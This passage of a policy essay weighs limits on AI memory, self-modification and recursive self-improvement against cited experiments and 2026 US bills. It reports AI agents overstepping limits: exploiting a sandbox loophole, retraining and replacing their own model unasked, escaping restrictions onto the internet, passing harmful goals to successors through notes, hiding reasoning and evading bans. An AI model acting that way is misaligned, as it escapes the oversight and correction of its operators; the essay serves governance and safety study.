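"Session" needs a definition too. A chat ends when the user closes the window, but an agent may work on one job for weeks. If a rule required operators to erase memory after every session, an operator could comply without erasing anything by never ending the session.

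### Why change after testing matters

Regulators and companies usually test an AI system before release and then rely on the result. If the system keeps learning, that result describes an earlier version of it. Goemans and colleagues warn that a model whose weights keep changing could drift into unsafe behaviour, either because malicious users feed it bad data or because it accidentally unlearns its safety training. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) adds that "successful adaptation is not evidence that safety survived the update". For instance, a delivery robot might learn a faster route but stop slowing down near a school.

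Memory also lets an AI system carry out a plan over several sessions. DeChant argues that elaborate deception requires memory, because a system that lies over a long period must keep track of what it did and what it told people. Such a system could also learn when safety audits usually happen and behave well at those times. As evidence, he cites an experiment in which GPT-4, under pressure to act illegally in a simulation, deceived people about three times as often when it had a scratchpad for its reasoning. But that scratchpad was part of a single session, so the experiment provides little evidence about memory that lasts across sessions.

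A third concern is that changes can spread to other systems. An operator can copy a folder of notes in seconds and give it to a thousand agents. Notes from earlier copies helped the small models in Anthropic's worm experiments, and one agent's bad lesson could spread the same way.

DeChant also thinks memory can make AI safer. People cannot watch everything an agent does, so an accurate memory of its actions would help them monitor it and explain its mistakes. An agent with internet access can find almost any public fact or skill, but its own history isn't public. That history is the easiest kind of information to keep from the agent if its operator stores it separately.

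### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

The clearest example of a system that changes while it works is the Pokémon-playing agent in *Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a project that Rana and Singh cited as a warning. The agent starts with a view of the screen, a text map of the surrounding area and a set of buttons. At regular intervals, the same model reads the record of recent play and looks for signs of failure, such as walking in circles. It then revises the agent's prompt, memory, skills (some of which are short programs) and the helper agents that handle recurring tasks such as battles.

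The game never restarts, so each revision takes effect in the next step. When the agent began writing its own navigation programs, their routes were almost 50% longer than the best possible ones, but the excess soon fell below 10%.

With Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the agent reached all 31 milestones in the tested part of Pokémon Emerald, at a typical cost of $130. A minimal version, with no memory, skills or helpers, reached 98% of them for $215. With a much weaker model, Flash-Lite, the minimal version reached 20% of the milestones and the self-revising versions reached at most 13%. In this test, a ban on self-revision would not have hurt users of the weaker model, but it would have raised costs for users of the stronger one. If that pattern holds elsewhere, companies will have more reason to resist such a ban as models improve.

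In a further experiment, Karten and colleagues also updated the weights of an open model. The model played 256 steps at a time while its scaffold kept changing. Another model scored its play, and Gemini supplied better moves where the play was weak. The researchers trained the open model on these corrections before it continued from the same point in the game. The trained model made progress that the untrained model could not.

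None of these experiments measured safety, and the agent only played a game. But earlier runs, in which people still helped revise the scaffold, show how a self-written memory can go wrong. One agent replaced a working tool for choosing destinations from a menu with a new one, and wrote in its permanent memory that it must trust the new tool's output. It then called the tool in the wrong format and was stuck for 1,003 turns, or about three and a half hours. Another agent found a loophole in its sandbox that let it press buttons automatically, and turned the loophole into a general-purpose skill without being asked. That was harmless in Pokémon, but an agent that managed a company's servers could save a workaround in the same way.

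### How ordinary memories erode safety

Other experiments did measure safety, and several found that it declined even without an attacker. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studied office assistants that built up memories of thousands of routine messages at a medical practice, a university registrar's office and the energy company Enron. After every 200 messages, the researchers paused the assistant and gave it the same 40 requests, which they also gave to an assistant with no memory. They counted a failure only if the assistant with memory acted unsafely, the one without memory did not, and the unsafe content came from a stored item.

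Failures became more common as memories accumulated. In one of the researchers' illustrations, an assistant answers a diabetic patient's question about medication with details from another patient's records. Another assistant had stored a summary of two employees' severance payments, £15,000 and £25,000, and promised a third employee £20,000.

Memory designs that searched the whole history for related material reached failure rates of about 30% to 50% in the medical and university scenarios, while one that favoured recent messages mostly stayed between 10% and 20%. The tests included requests that had caused trouble in a pilot run, so these rates don't show how often ordinary users would encounter the problem. They are better evidence that the problem grows with the amount stored.

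Al-Tawaha and colleagues found the same trend in agents that work on a programmer's computer. The more harmless notes the researchers added, up to 20,000 tokens, the more often agents followed an old note of their own that exposed passwords. No agent remarked that this was unsafe.

Memory can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a programming agent work through a set of ordinary software problems three times and write down the strategies that helped. The agent refused 99.4% of requests to write malicious code before it had any notes, but only 54.4% with them, although its weights had not changed. The share of requests for which it produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

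An instruction to treat the notes as references, not rules, brought the refusal rate back up to 66.9%. The instruction is easy to add, but it recovered only about a quarter of the loss.

In another experiment, Shao and colleagues tested a customer service agent every ten rounds over 100 rounds of simulated conversations. Its behaviour was stable until round 50. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating for it, and learned to offer refunds too freely. By round 60 its safety had collapsed, although a regulator who tested it at round 50 would have approved it.

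The harm in the earlier experiments was accidental. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a system with bad intentions could use memory to pass them on. An agent was given instructions that made it favour a harmful goal, in a session where it could not act on that goal. A second agent, with ordinary instructions, then started work with the first agent's notes. In 58% of runs, the first agent recorded the goal and the second carried it out. The figure was 18% when the first agent's instructions described only its values, not a particular goal, and zero without the altered instructions.

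Das and colleagues created the bad intentions themselves and used an automated search to find the instructions that worked best, so these percentages don't estimate how often today's systems would do this. The experiment does show that a well-behaved agent will often act on a predecessor's notes, even if the predecessor was a different model. In some pairings, a goal persisted through 100 unrelated sessions. In others it disappeared, once because an agent in a later session recognised the note as malicious and wrote a warning beside it, which it could not have done without memory.

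### Erasing memory after each session

Shao and colleagues found no unsafe answers in their customer service, sales, medical and finance scenarios when the models had no memory, so a rule requiring everything to be erased after each session would remove much of the problem. But it would have to cover more than the official notes.

When Das and colleagues removed the memory tool but left the file system, agents wrote the goal to an ordinary file in 74% of sessions. Later agents often failed to find or open the file, so they acted on the goal in only 11% of runs, compared with 71% for the same combinations of model and scenario with memory. The researchers had tuned their instructions for agents with a memory tool, and retuning them for agents without one might have raised the 11%.

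A rule could require operators to erase files too, but a programming agent's files are the product its customer pays for. The agent could leave a message in a code comment, and erasing everything it wrote would destroy its work. Some agents have also turned a service meant for something else into a shared message board.

Erasing memory makes an AI system less useful for some tasks but not others. It makes no difference to a single translation. In Pokémon Red, an agent that inherited its scaffold from an earlier run and kept revising it reached every milestone with fewer button presses than one that started from nothing. In Pokémon Emerald, with the strongest model, inheritance made little difference to efficiency or completion. *Recurrent Harness for Agentic Continual Learning* (2026), from Meta, gives a more general reason to keep old notes, which is that erasing them would remove corrections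 as well as errors. After each task, its agent corrected earlier reflections that had proved outdated or too sweeping, and it outperformed simpler kinds of memory on three sets of tests.

### Capping how long memory lasts

A milder rule is a retention cap, which might let an assistant keep notes for 30 days. The assistant that favoured recent messages offers some support for this, since its failure rate hardly rose as its history grew. However, its design limited which messages it used, not their age in days. A busy assistant can collect more in a week than a quiet one does in a year, so a limit on the amount stored may be closer to what the experiment tested.

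A cap would not have helped with the refunds, because the agent learned the wrong lesson and acted on it within ten rounds. An agent could also get around a cap by summarising its old notes. If it rewrote a 29-day-old note, the same information would be in a new file. To prevent this, the law would have to count from the date the system first acquired the information, and operators would need to track that date through every summary.

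Customers would lose information they need only occasionally. An assistant that helps with a yearly tax return would lose its record of the previous return eleven months before the customer needed it. A company could let customers save important notes and add them again by hand, which would preserve most of the benefit for those who remembered to do it.

### Freezing the weights

Most companies already leave the weights unchanged between releases, so a rule requiring this would change little for them today. It would keep one part of the system as it was when tested and prevent the gradual decline in safety that Shao and colleagues saw in every model that trained itself. An extra round of safety training raised one model's score only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original score.

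But an AI system can change even when its model's weights are frozen. The programming agent that lost almost half of its refusals had frozen weights, and so did the Pokémon agent in its first set of experiments. *Harness Continual Learning* (2026) describes a method in which the model stays fixed while its prompts, memory and tools keep changing.

Someone also has to prevent agents from unfreezing the weights. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026, reports an experiment in which a programming agent and a translation application ran on the same open model. The application was meant to translate plain requests into an invented query language, but it got every test question wrong. The researchers told the agent to make the application work, without mentioning training. The agent retrained the shared model and installed the new version, which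 would also run future instances of the agent.

Irregular also showed that this kind of retraining could remove a refusal the model had learned, and could store sensitive information in the model that it later repeated. The agent had access to the weights and training tools, and could install a new model. Agents were less likely to retrain the model when the application offered an obvious, simpler repair. Because an ordinary request to fix a program can lead an agent to retrain and replace a model, a ban on continual learning also needs to limit agents' permissions.

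Freezing a system's weights will have greater drawbacks if continual learning becomes practical. *Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026) argues that a fixed system is not a safer alternative, because as the world changes, it either gets worse or needs people to step in. For example, a fraud detector with frozen weights would miss new kinds of fraud. This is a strong objection to a permanent freeze but a much weaker one to a freeze between approved versions, since people can retrain the detector every month and test it before release. The customer then has to wait for the update, which could be expensive if fraudsters change their methods every week.

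### Requiring memory that people can read

DeChant would allow memory under four conditions. People should be able to understand it, users should be able to add and delete items, operators should be able to detach it from the rest of the system, and the agent should not be able to edit its own memory. Written notes can meet all four. Continual learning fails the first three, so applying the conditions strictly would also require frozen weights.

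The fourth condition would forbid much of what makes recent agents effective. The agents from Meta and in *Continual Harness* improve by revising old entries, and an agent that could only add new ones would have to keep its mistakes in memory. A compromise would let agents write corrections while the operator keeps the original entries.

Readable memories also take up more space. DeChant expects that raw records such as video will be too large to store and search, so developers will compress them into forms that people can understand only through summaries, which they will have to trust. Requiring plain text would avoid this, but it would slow searches and lose details that are hard to put into words, such as how a robot should grip a cup.

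The main weakness of the rule is that a readable note can look harmless. Das and colleagues had another AI model screen each note before the system stored it. The goal spread in 27% of runs with screening, compared with 58% without it. The screening caught openly harmful notes fairly well but missed many that resembled ordinary office policies. A person would face the same difficulty and would also have far too much text to read. In some of the experiments, 100 sessions produced about 58 kilobytes of notes, or roughly 10,000 words. If a company had 100,000 customers with 100 sessions each, it would accumulate about a billion words.

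Automatic checks may work better when the system is about to use a memory, because the new request shows whether the memory belongs there. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that compared the memory with the request, and it caught at least 97% of the failures in their medical and university scenarios. Judging by its scores, roughly half of its alarms were false. That rate would be tolerable if an alarm only made the assistant answer without its memory, but not if a person had to investigate each one. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends separate controls on writing, keeping, retrieving and deleting memories, which would let a regulator be strict about one step and lenient about another.

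### Medical devices as a precedent

Regulators already supervise medical AI that changes after approval. It may need updates because patients, scanners and treatments differ between hospitals and change over time. If every update required a new application, manufacturers would have to choose between improving a product and keeping it legal.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers get advance approval for changes to a device. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), manufacturers should submit a plan that describes the changes, explains how they will be developed, tested and installed, and assesses their effects. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that manufacturers can then make the planned changes without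 a new application for each, though other modifications can still require one. According to the National Law Review, an earlier version of the guidance also covered updates that the software installs automatically, or "continuous learning".

Suppose a company sells software that looks for tumours in chest X-rays and wants to retrain it every three months on images from new hospitals. Its plan could set aside 5,000 test images and allow an update only if the software still found at least 95% of the tumours in them. The company could release an update that passed straight to hospitals. If it also wanted the software to look for broken ribs, which the plan didn't cover, it would have to go back to the FDA.

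In *Co-Lifecycle Governance for Learning Medical AI*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) compare this system with those of the EU and South Korea. They regard the US approach as the most predictable for manufacturers, but note that it relies heavily on companies to monitor themselves. Change plans also provide less structure for unplanned changes, which may be the most dangerous kind, such as a decline in accuracy when the patient population changes.

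The EU puts more weight on proof and liability. Under its AI Act, a high-risk medical system must pass an assessment before sale, and its provider must keep detailed technical records and preserve human oversight. The Act also allows a form of advance approval, since changes the provider specified at the first assessment don't count as a "substantial modification" requiring a new assessment. Lee and colleagues add that under the EU's new product liability rules, a manufacturer may be strictly liable if its records are too poor for a court to work out how a failure happened. That gives companies a reason to document what their software learned, but the paperwork can slow useful updates.

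South Korea has a separate law for digital medical products, which combines planned updates with documentation duties. The country's national insurance and safety databases could also help regulators notice when a product gets worse. Korean regulators judge software by what it does rather than what its maker calls it. In 2020 they approved a Samsung blood pressure app as a medical device without treating the whole phone platform as one. By the same logic, a wellness app could become a medical device if updates gradually led it to recommend treatments.

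All three systems allow learning, but mostly slow learning. Lee and colleagues neither assume nor recommend software that retrains itself at the bedside, partly because doctors may not find out for months whether a diagnosis was right.

Change plans would be harder to use for a general-purpose assistant. The X-ray software does one task with known correct answers, while the assistant does thousands, many with no agreed answer. Each customer's notes also make the assistant a slightly different system, and no regulator could test every version. A plan could still specify what kinds of notes the assistant may write, which tests it must keep passing, and when the operator must return to an older version. *Harness Continual Learning* describes a small-scale version of such a process that keeps each proposed change out of the running system until an evaluator has checked that it helps and that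 earlier skills still work. But *Towards Safe World Models* finds little direct evidence so far that anyone can automate this kind of re-approval for systems that update continuously.

### Privacy and companion chatbot laws

Some laws affect what AI systems remember, for reasons unrelated to keeping AI under control. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation forbids organisations from keeping personal data in identifiable form longer than their purpose requires, and often gives people the right to have it erased. These duties can apply to an assistant's notes. They are much harder to fulfil if continual learning has stored the information in the model's weights.

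New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, defines them as systems that simulate a human relationship, partly by retaining information from earlier sessions. Operators must respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and regularly remind users that they are not talking to a person. The law doesn't limit how much a companion may remember or for how long.

Neither law limits memory in order to prevent a loss of control over AI. The European rules come closer in practice because they can force a company to delete stored notes, but they apply only to information about people. A note with instructions for future sessions to switch off a monitoring program would contain no personal data, so the company could keep it indefinitely.

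## Self-improvement and other features in proposed laws

Members of the US Congress proposed several bills in 2026 that would restrict particular traits of AI systems to keep them under human control. The broadest is Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, S. 5493 in the Senate. It would ban superintelligence and any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Most of these characteristics are abilities, but at least one is closer to a design feature.

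### The six precursors

The bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six, according to Reason. Reason names two of them, and Roll Call names another three. The sixth may be resistance to being switched off, because a press release from Sen. Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (3 September 2026), gave "subverting shutdown commands" as an example of the dangerous abilities the bill would cover.

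| Precursor | Type | What an inspector would have to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | capability | how much of the research the system can do, or how much it speeds research up |
| Getting around restrictions to hack into computers | capability | which defences it can defeat |
| Helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | capability | how much it adds to what people could do without it |
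| Deceiving humans | capability, or neither | whether it can deceive, or whether it tends to |
| Modifying its own functions | architectural feature | which of its own parts it has permission to change |
| Subverting shutdown commands (possibly the sixth) | capability, or neither | whether it can resist shutdown, or whether it tends to |

Deception is hard to classify. Any chatbot that can write a convincing speech for a villain can also write a convincing lie, so a ban on the ability would cover nearly all chatbots. A narrower ban might cover only systems that tend to deceive people without being told to. That tendency is neither an ability nor a design feature. It can change with the instructions a model receives, and testers can only estimate how often it appears.

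Self-modification is the only one of the five traits that a regulator could treat as an architectural feature, because an inspector could read an agent's settings and see whether it may rewrite its own prompt, tools or weights. But the trait is very broad. It would cover the Pokémon-playing agent in *Continual Harness*, which rewrote its prompt and skills throughout the game. It might also cover an assistant that saves notes on how to do its job better, in which case the bill would restrict lasting memory without mentioning it.

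If the trait refers to what a system could do with the right access, it becomes a capability again. In Irregular's experiment, a programming agent retrained the model it was running on because that was one way to fix a translation application. Many programming agents could probably do the same if they had the weights and the training tools.

### One trait is enough

A system with a single precursor would be illegal. Reason reports that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy it, and that deployment includes use inside the company that built it. That definition of deployment matters because AI companies automate their research internally, often with models they haven't released.

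The ban on possession would apply to people who have never trained a model. In Palisade's experiments, the open model Qwen3.6-27B broke into other computers and copied itself onto them. Anyone who has its weights on a hard drive might therefore possess a system with the hacking trait.

Each test on such a list also adds its own errors. If each of six tests wrongly flagged 5% of harmless systems, and the errors were independent, the six together would flag about 26%. Requiring two or more traits would reduce these false alarms and be closer to Rana and Singh's scheme, which tests for a combination of properties that lets AI evolve. However, it would miss a system whose only listed trait was being extremely good at hacking.

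Letting a single trait trigger restrictions makes more sense for some traits than for others. Help with designing a biological weapon is dangerous whatever else the system can do. The danger from self-modification depends much more on what the system can change and what else it has access to. A better bill might ban help with biological weapons outright and restrict self-modification only in combination with other features, such as permission to rent servers.

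The bill's temporary pause on advanced AI has a much simpler trigger, which is training a system with 10²⁵ or more operations (Stan, 2026, *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*). A developer can calculate the number of operations before training starts, but has no comparable way to learn in advance whether a model will be able to deceive people.

### The sponsors' case for acting early

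Sanders and Casar want to intervene before anyone builds superintelligence, because they think companies are already losing control of their models. Their main example is from July 2026, when more than 1,000 OpenAI agents found a way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice, according to Sen. Sanders's office. The press release also cites the use of AI to create new viruses as a sign that AI could help people develop biological weapons.

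The sponsors add that companies have already accepted the principle. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each said they would stop or pause development if their technology became too advanced for them to keep safe. Casar told reporters that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk.

The July incident is good evidence for restricting hacking and agents' access to networks. It is weaker evidence for restricting automated research, because the agents were attacking computers, not building a better model. A more direct argument comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, which says that automated research could bring dangerous abilities sooner than people can prepare defences and could reduce human oversight of how new models are made. If models improved much faster than the methods companies use to monitor them, incidents like the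 one in July could become more harmful. The danger would be greater if a model with harmful tendencies were in charge of developing the next one.

IFP says these risks are hard to evaluate with existing evidence. Full automation might only keep progress at its present rate, and a shortage of data could slow it. Progress on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, might not carry over to messier work.

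Some people at the companies support the bill anyway. Cappelletti quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that nobody should take that gamble. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the problem seriously but asked for "a more measured approach".

The bill had little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress, and it will lapse when that Congress ends in early January 2027. Casar has since called for the next Congress to take up a "skinny bill" limited to recursive self-improvement, and he thinks this narrower bill might attract some Republicans. Its effect would depend almost entirely on how it defined recursive self-improvement.

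### Whether the ban covers models already in use

Casar pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act when asked how a ban on recursive self-improvement would work. But *Reason* notes that the bill uses the phrase only once and never defines it. The nearest substitute for a definition is the bill's first precursor, "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development.

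Reason then bases an argument on the sponsors' own statements. When they announced the bill, they said that today's models can hack into computers by getting around restrictions and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The bill lists both abilities as precursors. If the sponsors are right about the models, their bill would outlaw systems that leading companies have already built, even though Casar said it would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs.

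The objection is strongest for hacking. Both Astra models succeeded on the Zero Energy network, so it would be hard to argue that they lack the trait.

For research, the rule's scope depends on what "automate" covers. Reason argues that people can debate whether a speed-up "greatly" accelerates research, but that "automate" has no such qualifier. A defence lawyer could reply that automating "the process" means automating all of it, and that a model which writes code for human researchers automates only a part. On that reading, no company would break the rule until people had almost no role left, which is later than the sponsors want. On Reason's reading, the rule might cover a program that adjusts a network's settings automatically, a technique that predates chatbots.

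A press release wouldn't determine which reading a court adopted. The sponsors could remove much of the uncertainty by stating which research tasks count and how much of each the system must do without help. They could also exempt existing models, but would then have to explain why traits dangerous enough to justify prison terms when a new model has them are acceptable in an existing one.

### Khanna's and Sherman's proposals

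In September 2026, Representative Ro Khanna gave CNBC a summary of his planned Human Control Over AI Act (Stan, 2026, *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports*). The bill would ban recursive self-improvement and any model that alters, by itself, its "core objectives" or the controls for containing it and shutting it down. Companies could do these things only once federal safeguards existed and a new agency had approved.

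Rules on containment and shutdown controls would be fairly easy to check. A shutdown control is usually a program or a setting, and an inspector can see which accounts have permission to change it. If the agent's account has that permission, the company has broken the rule or is about to. An agent might still gain more access by stealing a password, so the inspector would also need records of what the agent did.

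"Core objectives" are much harder to identify. An operator's standing instructions are written down, but a model also has tendencies from its training that nobody can read in the weights. An agent that rewrote its instructions would clearly change its objectives, but one that retrained itself to write better code might change them by accident without the company or the agency noticing.

Khanna's plan would partly make up for this by placing independent auditors inside every leading AI company. They would report directly to the agency, which would also license training and release. Employees who disabled logging, containment or kill switches would face criminal penalties. These measures would help an auditor establish who changed a control and whether anyone approved it, but they would help less in deciding whether a model had improved itself "recursively", unless the final text defines the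 word.

Representative Brad Sherman's proposals list more traits but would do less about them. *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, from Sherman's office, describes a bill to fund research grants and a programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that develops measurement methods. Researchers would look for ways to monitor for and prevent self-awareness, ambition, self-preservation and self-replication in AI systems. Sherman consulted Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, when preparing the bill. The bill bans nothing, which is reasonable for self-awareness because it has no accepted test. Self-replication is easier to define and observe, and a legislature could regulate it without waiting for the research results.

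Sherman (2026) also tried to put some of these traits into a legal definition. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed in June, would extend a term in a House bill to any AI process that "may possess" certain properties. These include "indicator properties" of self-awareness, such as the capacity to keep and use "an internal model of itself over time". The amendment also lists recursively self-improving AI, hacking, deception and avoiding shutdown, without defining them.

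The self-awareness clause would cover some ordinary machines. A factory robot keeps a model of its own arm to avoid hitting things, and an assistant that records which of its approaches failed also has a simple model of itself. The words "may possess" extend the definition to systems that nobody has shown to have the property. But the amendment only widens a definition, so its effect would depend on how the rest of the bill used the term.

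| Proposal | Traits it names | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | six precursors, including automated AI research and self-modification | a ban, with prison for violations |
| Human Control Over AI Act (planned) | recursive self-improvement; self-made changes to objectives, containment or shutdown controls | a ban until an agency approves |
| Sherman's amendment | self-awareness, self-improvement, hacking, deception, shutdown avoidance | a wider legal definition |
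| AI Research and Threat Assessment Act | self-awareness, ambition, self-preservation, self-replication | research on monitoring and prevention |

### Three cases of self-improvement

"Recursive self-improvement" usually means that AI designs and builds better AI, which then does the same. Whether the term works in law depends on how it applies to companies' use of AI in research.

Suppose an AI model writes code for its developer's next model, and staff review each change. The next model will be better partly because of this code, and it will then write code for its own successor. This is already recursive self-improvement in a loose sense, but people decide what to build and check the result. A law that covered it would apply to nearly every AI company and to much of their ordinary programming.

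A law that exempted self-improvement when staff review the changes would have to say what counts as review. If reviewers spend 30 minutes on each of 1,000 changes a week, they need 500 hours. If AI raises the number of changes to 20,000 a week and the company hires no more reviewers, they have a minute and a half for each. Staff would still nominally review every change, but they could no longer understand most of them.

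In the second case, the AI also chooses which experiments to run. IFP calls this separate skill "research taste" and finds the evidence of progress less clear than for writing code. In one project it describes, on an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97% in five to seven days, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time improved it by 23%. A ban on letting AI choose experiments would have stopped that project too, unless it exempted safety research. Such an exemption would give companies a reason to label as much of their research as possible as safety work.

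A company could also easily disguise an AI's choice of experiments as a person's. An AI could rank 50 possible experiments, and a manager could approve the top ten every morning without reading the rest. The company's records would show that a person had made each decision.

In the third case, the AI trains its successor on its own. It prepares the data, starts the training, tests the new model and puts it into service, and nobody approves any of these steps. Most people would call this recursive self-improvement if the successor then did the same. But a court could not observe any recursion until the second round, so a rule that applied only once recursion was observed would not keep the first successor out of service. A lawyer might also argue that the old model has not improved *itself*, because its weights are unchanged and the successor is a different model.

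| Case | Act's research precursor | Act's self-modification precursor | Khanna's ban on self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes code that staff review | covered if "automate" includes part of the process | probably not covered | probably not covered |
| AI chooses experiments | probably covered | probably not covered | unclear |
| AI trains its successor alone | covered | unclear, since the successor is a new model | covered, if a successor counts as "self" |

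A feature limit could be written without the words "self" or "recursive". It might forbid an AI system to start a training run above a set size, or to replace a model in service, without approval from a named person. An inspector could check compliance using account permissions and training logs, and the limit would apply to the first successor as well as later ones. However, it would cover only the third case. AI could still make the important discoveries in many small experiments, and a manager who understood none of them could approve the final run. The limit would guarantee that someone could stop the process, but that person might have no good basis for deciding when to do so.

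### How hard a speed-up is to measure

The first precursor also covers AI that "greatly" accelerates research, so a regulator would need to know how much AI speeds up research. Recent estimates differ. METR estimated in November 2026 that AI accounted for most of a rough doubling in Anthropic's rate of progress.

In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. In an interview the next month, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). In a prosecution over recursive self-improvement,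 the defence could cite the report to counter the interview.

Independent measurements haven't settled whether AI progress is speeding up. IFP notes that Anthropic's own tests showed its Mythos models rising above the earlier trend, while tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up across the field as of August 2026.

Some of the disagreement may be real, because companies use AI differently. AI can also do a great deal of the work without speeding up the whole very much. If AI makes a share *p* of the research work *s* times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, research as a whole becomes

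1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

times as fast. Suppose writing code is 20% of the work and AI makes it ten times as fast. Research then goes only 1.2 times as fast, because people still spend as long as before on everything else, including waiting for experiments to finish. If code is half the work, the figure is 1.8. To double the overall speed, AI would have to make about 56% of the work ten times as fast.

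Nobody outside a company can observe *p* or *s*, and progress may also speed up because of more chips or better researchers. To isolate the effect of AI, METR or a regulator must estimate how fast the company would have progressed without it. That estimate may be good enough to decide which companies to inspect more closely, but it is a poor basis for a prison sentence, since a company could cross the threshold without knowing it and two competent experts could disagree about whether it had.

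IFP suggests setting thresholds for particular research activities that are likely to cause severe risks. If a company exceeded one, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff into safety research or into making existing AI more widely available. IFP calls this "pacing", the word that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies used in a July 2026 letter asking the US government to prepare for such a step. IFP has not said exactly which activities should count, so the problem of defining them remains, but a mistake would do much less harm under this plan than under a ban. IFP would first require companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated research, which would give regulators better data for setting the thresholds.

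### Reasoning that nobody can read

Staff often rely on an AI's chain of thought to learn why it chose an experiment, but this helps only if the important reasoning is written there. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they had become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. It also found that no other monitoring method could yet fully replace visible reasoning.

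Lawmakers could therefore also limit unwritten reasoning, although no bill described here lists it. A complete ban is impossible because a neural network performs billions of operations to produce a single word, and none of them appear as text. Even a chatbot that answers "56" when asked for seven times eight has done some unwritten work.

A law could more plausibly restrict designs that replace written reasoning with something people can't read. Some experimental systems pass arrays of internal numbers from one step to the next instead of writing sentences, as current models do. An inspector with access to the design could tell whether a system does this without measuring how capable it is. A ban would disrupt little now because few products depend on these designs. It would disrupt more if they turned out to be cheaper to use than today's reasoning models, whose customers may pay for thousands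 of words of reasoning to get a short answer.

This rule would not have affected the institute's main finding, which is about how much a model can do *before* it writes anything. GPT-6 Astra, for example, solved long mathematics problems this way. A regulator could limit this ability by testing models on problems they must answer immediately and rejecting those that did too well, but that would be a capability limit with the usual weaknesses, including sandbagging. It would also penalise developers for making a model better at mathematics.

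A third possibility is to require written reasoning for important actions. Before changing a company's training code, for example, an agent would have to write down its reasons, and the operator would have to keep the record. Auditors could easily check that the record existed, but they would have difficulty checking whether it was true, because a model can choose an action first and produce a plausible explanation afterwards.

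Testers can partly check this by inserting an error into the written reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model probably didn't need the text. The text may still be honest, because a model that can solve a problem without writing out the steps may also write them out accurately. As models improve, they can solve more tasks this way, so the check becomes less useful for judging whether the text is a faithful account.

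A law could still forbid companies from making a model's written reasoning needlessly unreliable. If a developer rewards a model during training for reasoning that looks harmless, the model may learn to leave out the harmful parts and act on them anyway. Inspectors could check the training code for such rewards. They could also require the company to keep the original text, since a summary might omit what an investigator needs. These duties would preserve some evidence of how a model reached its decisions, as long as models still did a useful part of their reasoning in writing.

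## Whether a capable system can regain a missing feature

The main objection to feature limits is that a capable AI system might recreate a feature its developer had left out. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A system can use any place it can write to, and later read from, as a memory.
2. Copying a system takes only a file and a computer that can run it.
3. Capable agents find such places and computers when these would help with a task.
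4. A feature limit therefore works only while systems are not very capable, or while their surroundings block every such route.

The first premise is close to true by definition. An agent can leave a note in a shared document, a calendar entry or a comment in a program. But the note works as memory only if a later session reads it, and a session that starts with nothing from earlier sessions has no record of where to look. In Das and colleagues' experiments, later agents often missed the files that earlier ones had left.

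The second premise holds better for small models than for large ones. Agents in Palisade's tests could already copy open models between servers, but the largest models need data-centre chips, and their developers guard the weights.

The third premise has a longer history, and writers on AI safety call the underlying problem the "nearest unblocked strategy". According to *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, an AI whose programmers ban one strategy will often pick the most similar one that remains, which may be just as dangerous. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the AI safety reference site Arbital, describes a hypothetical AI whose goal is to make people happy. When its programmers forbid it to give people heroin, it turns to cocaine, and when they forbid other known drugs, it starts looking for a new one.

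Arbital predicts this problem only when the AI chooses actions by their consequences, the world offers more alternatives than the AI's designers can list, and the designers cannot state exactly what they want. A ban on the centre square in noughts and crosses would hold because a programmer can check every square, but nobody can check every place on a company's network where an agent could leave a message.

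A critic in the discussion below the article replied that sensible people wouldn't build an AI by giving it a goal and then penalising the bad ways of reaching it, and that any such design would fail for many other reasons too. Today's language models have no single written goal of this kind. But developers reward agents for completing tasks, and a limit on memory or communication removes some ways to complete them. If a task is hard enough, an agent may look for a substitute for the missing feature.

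### Ability, tendency and permission

The third premise combines the claim that capable agents *can* get around a limit with the claim that they *will*. Ability here means capability. Tendency is how often the system does something without being asked. Permission is what the operator allows through instructions, accounts, passwords and network settings.

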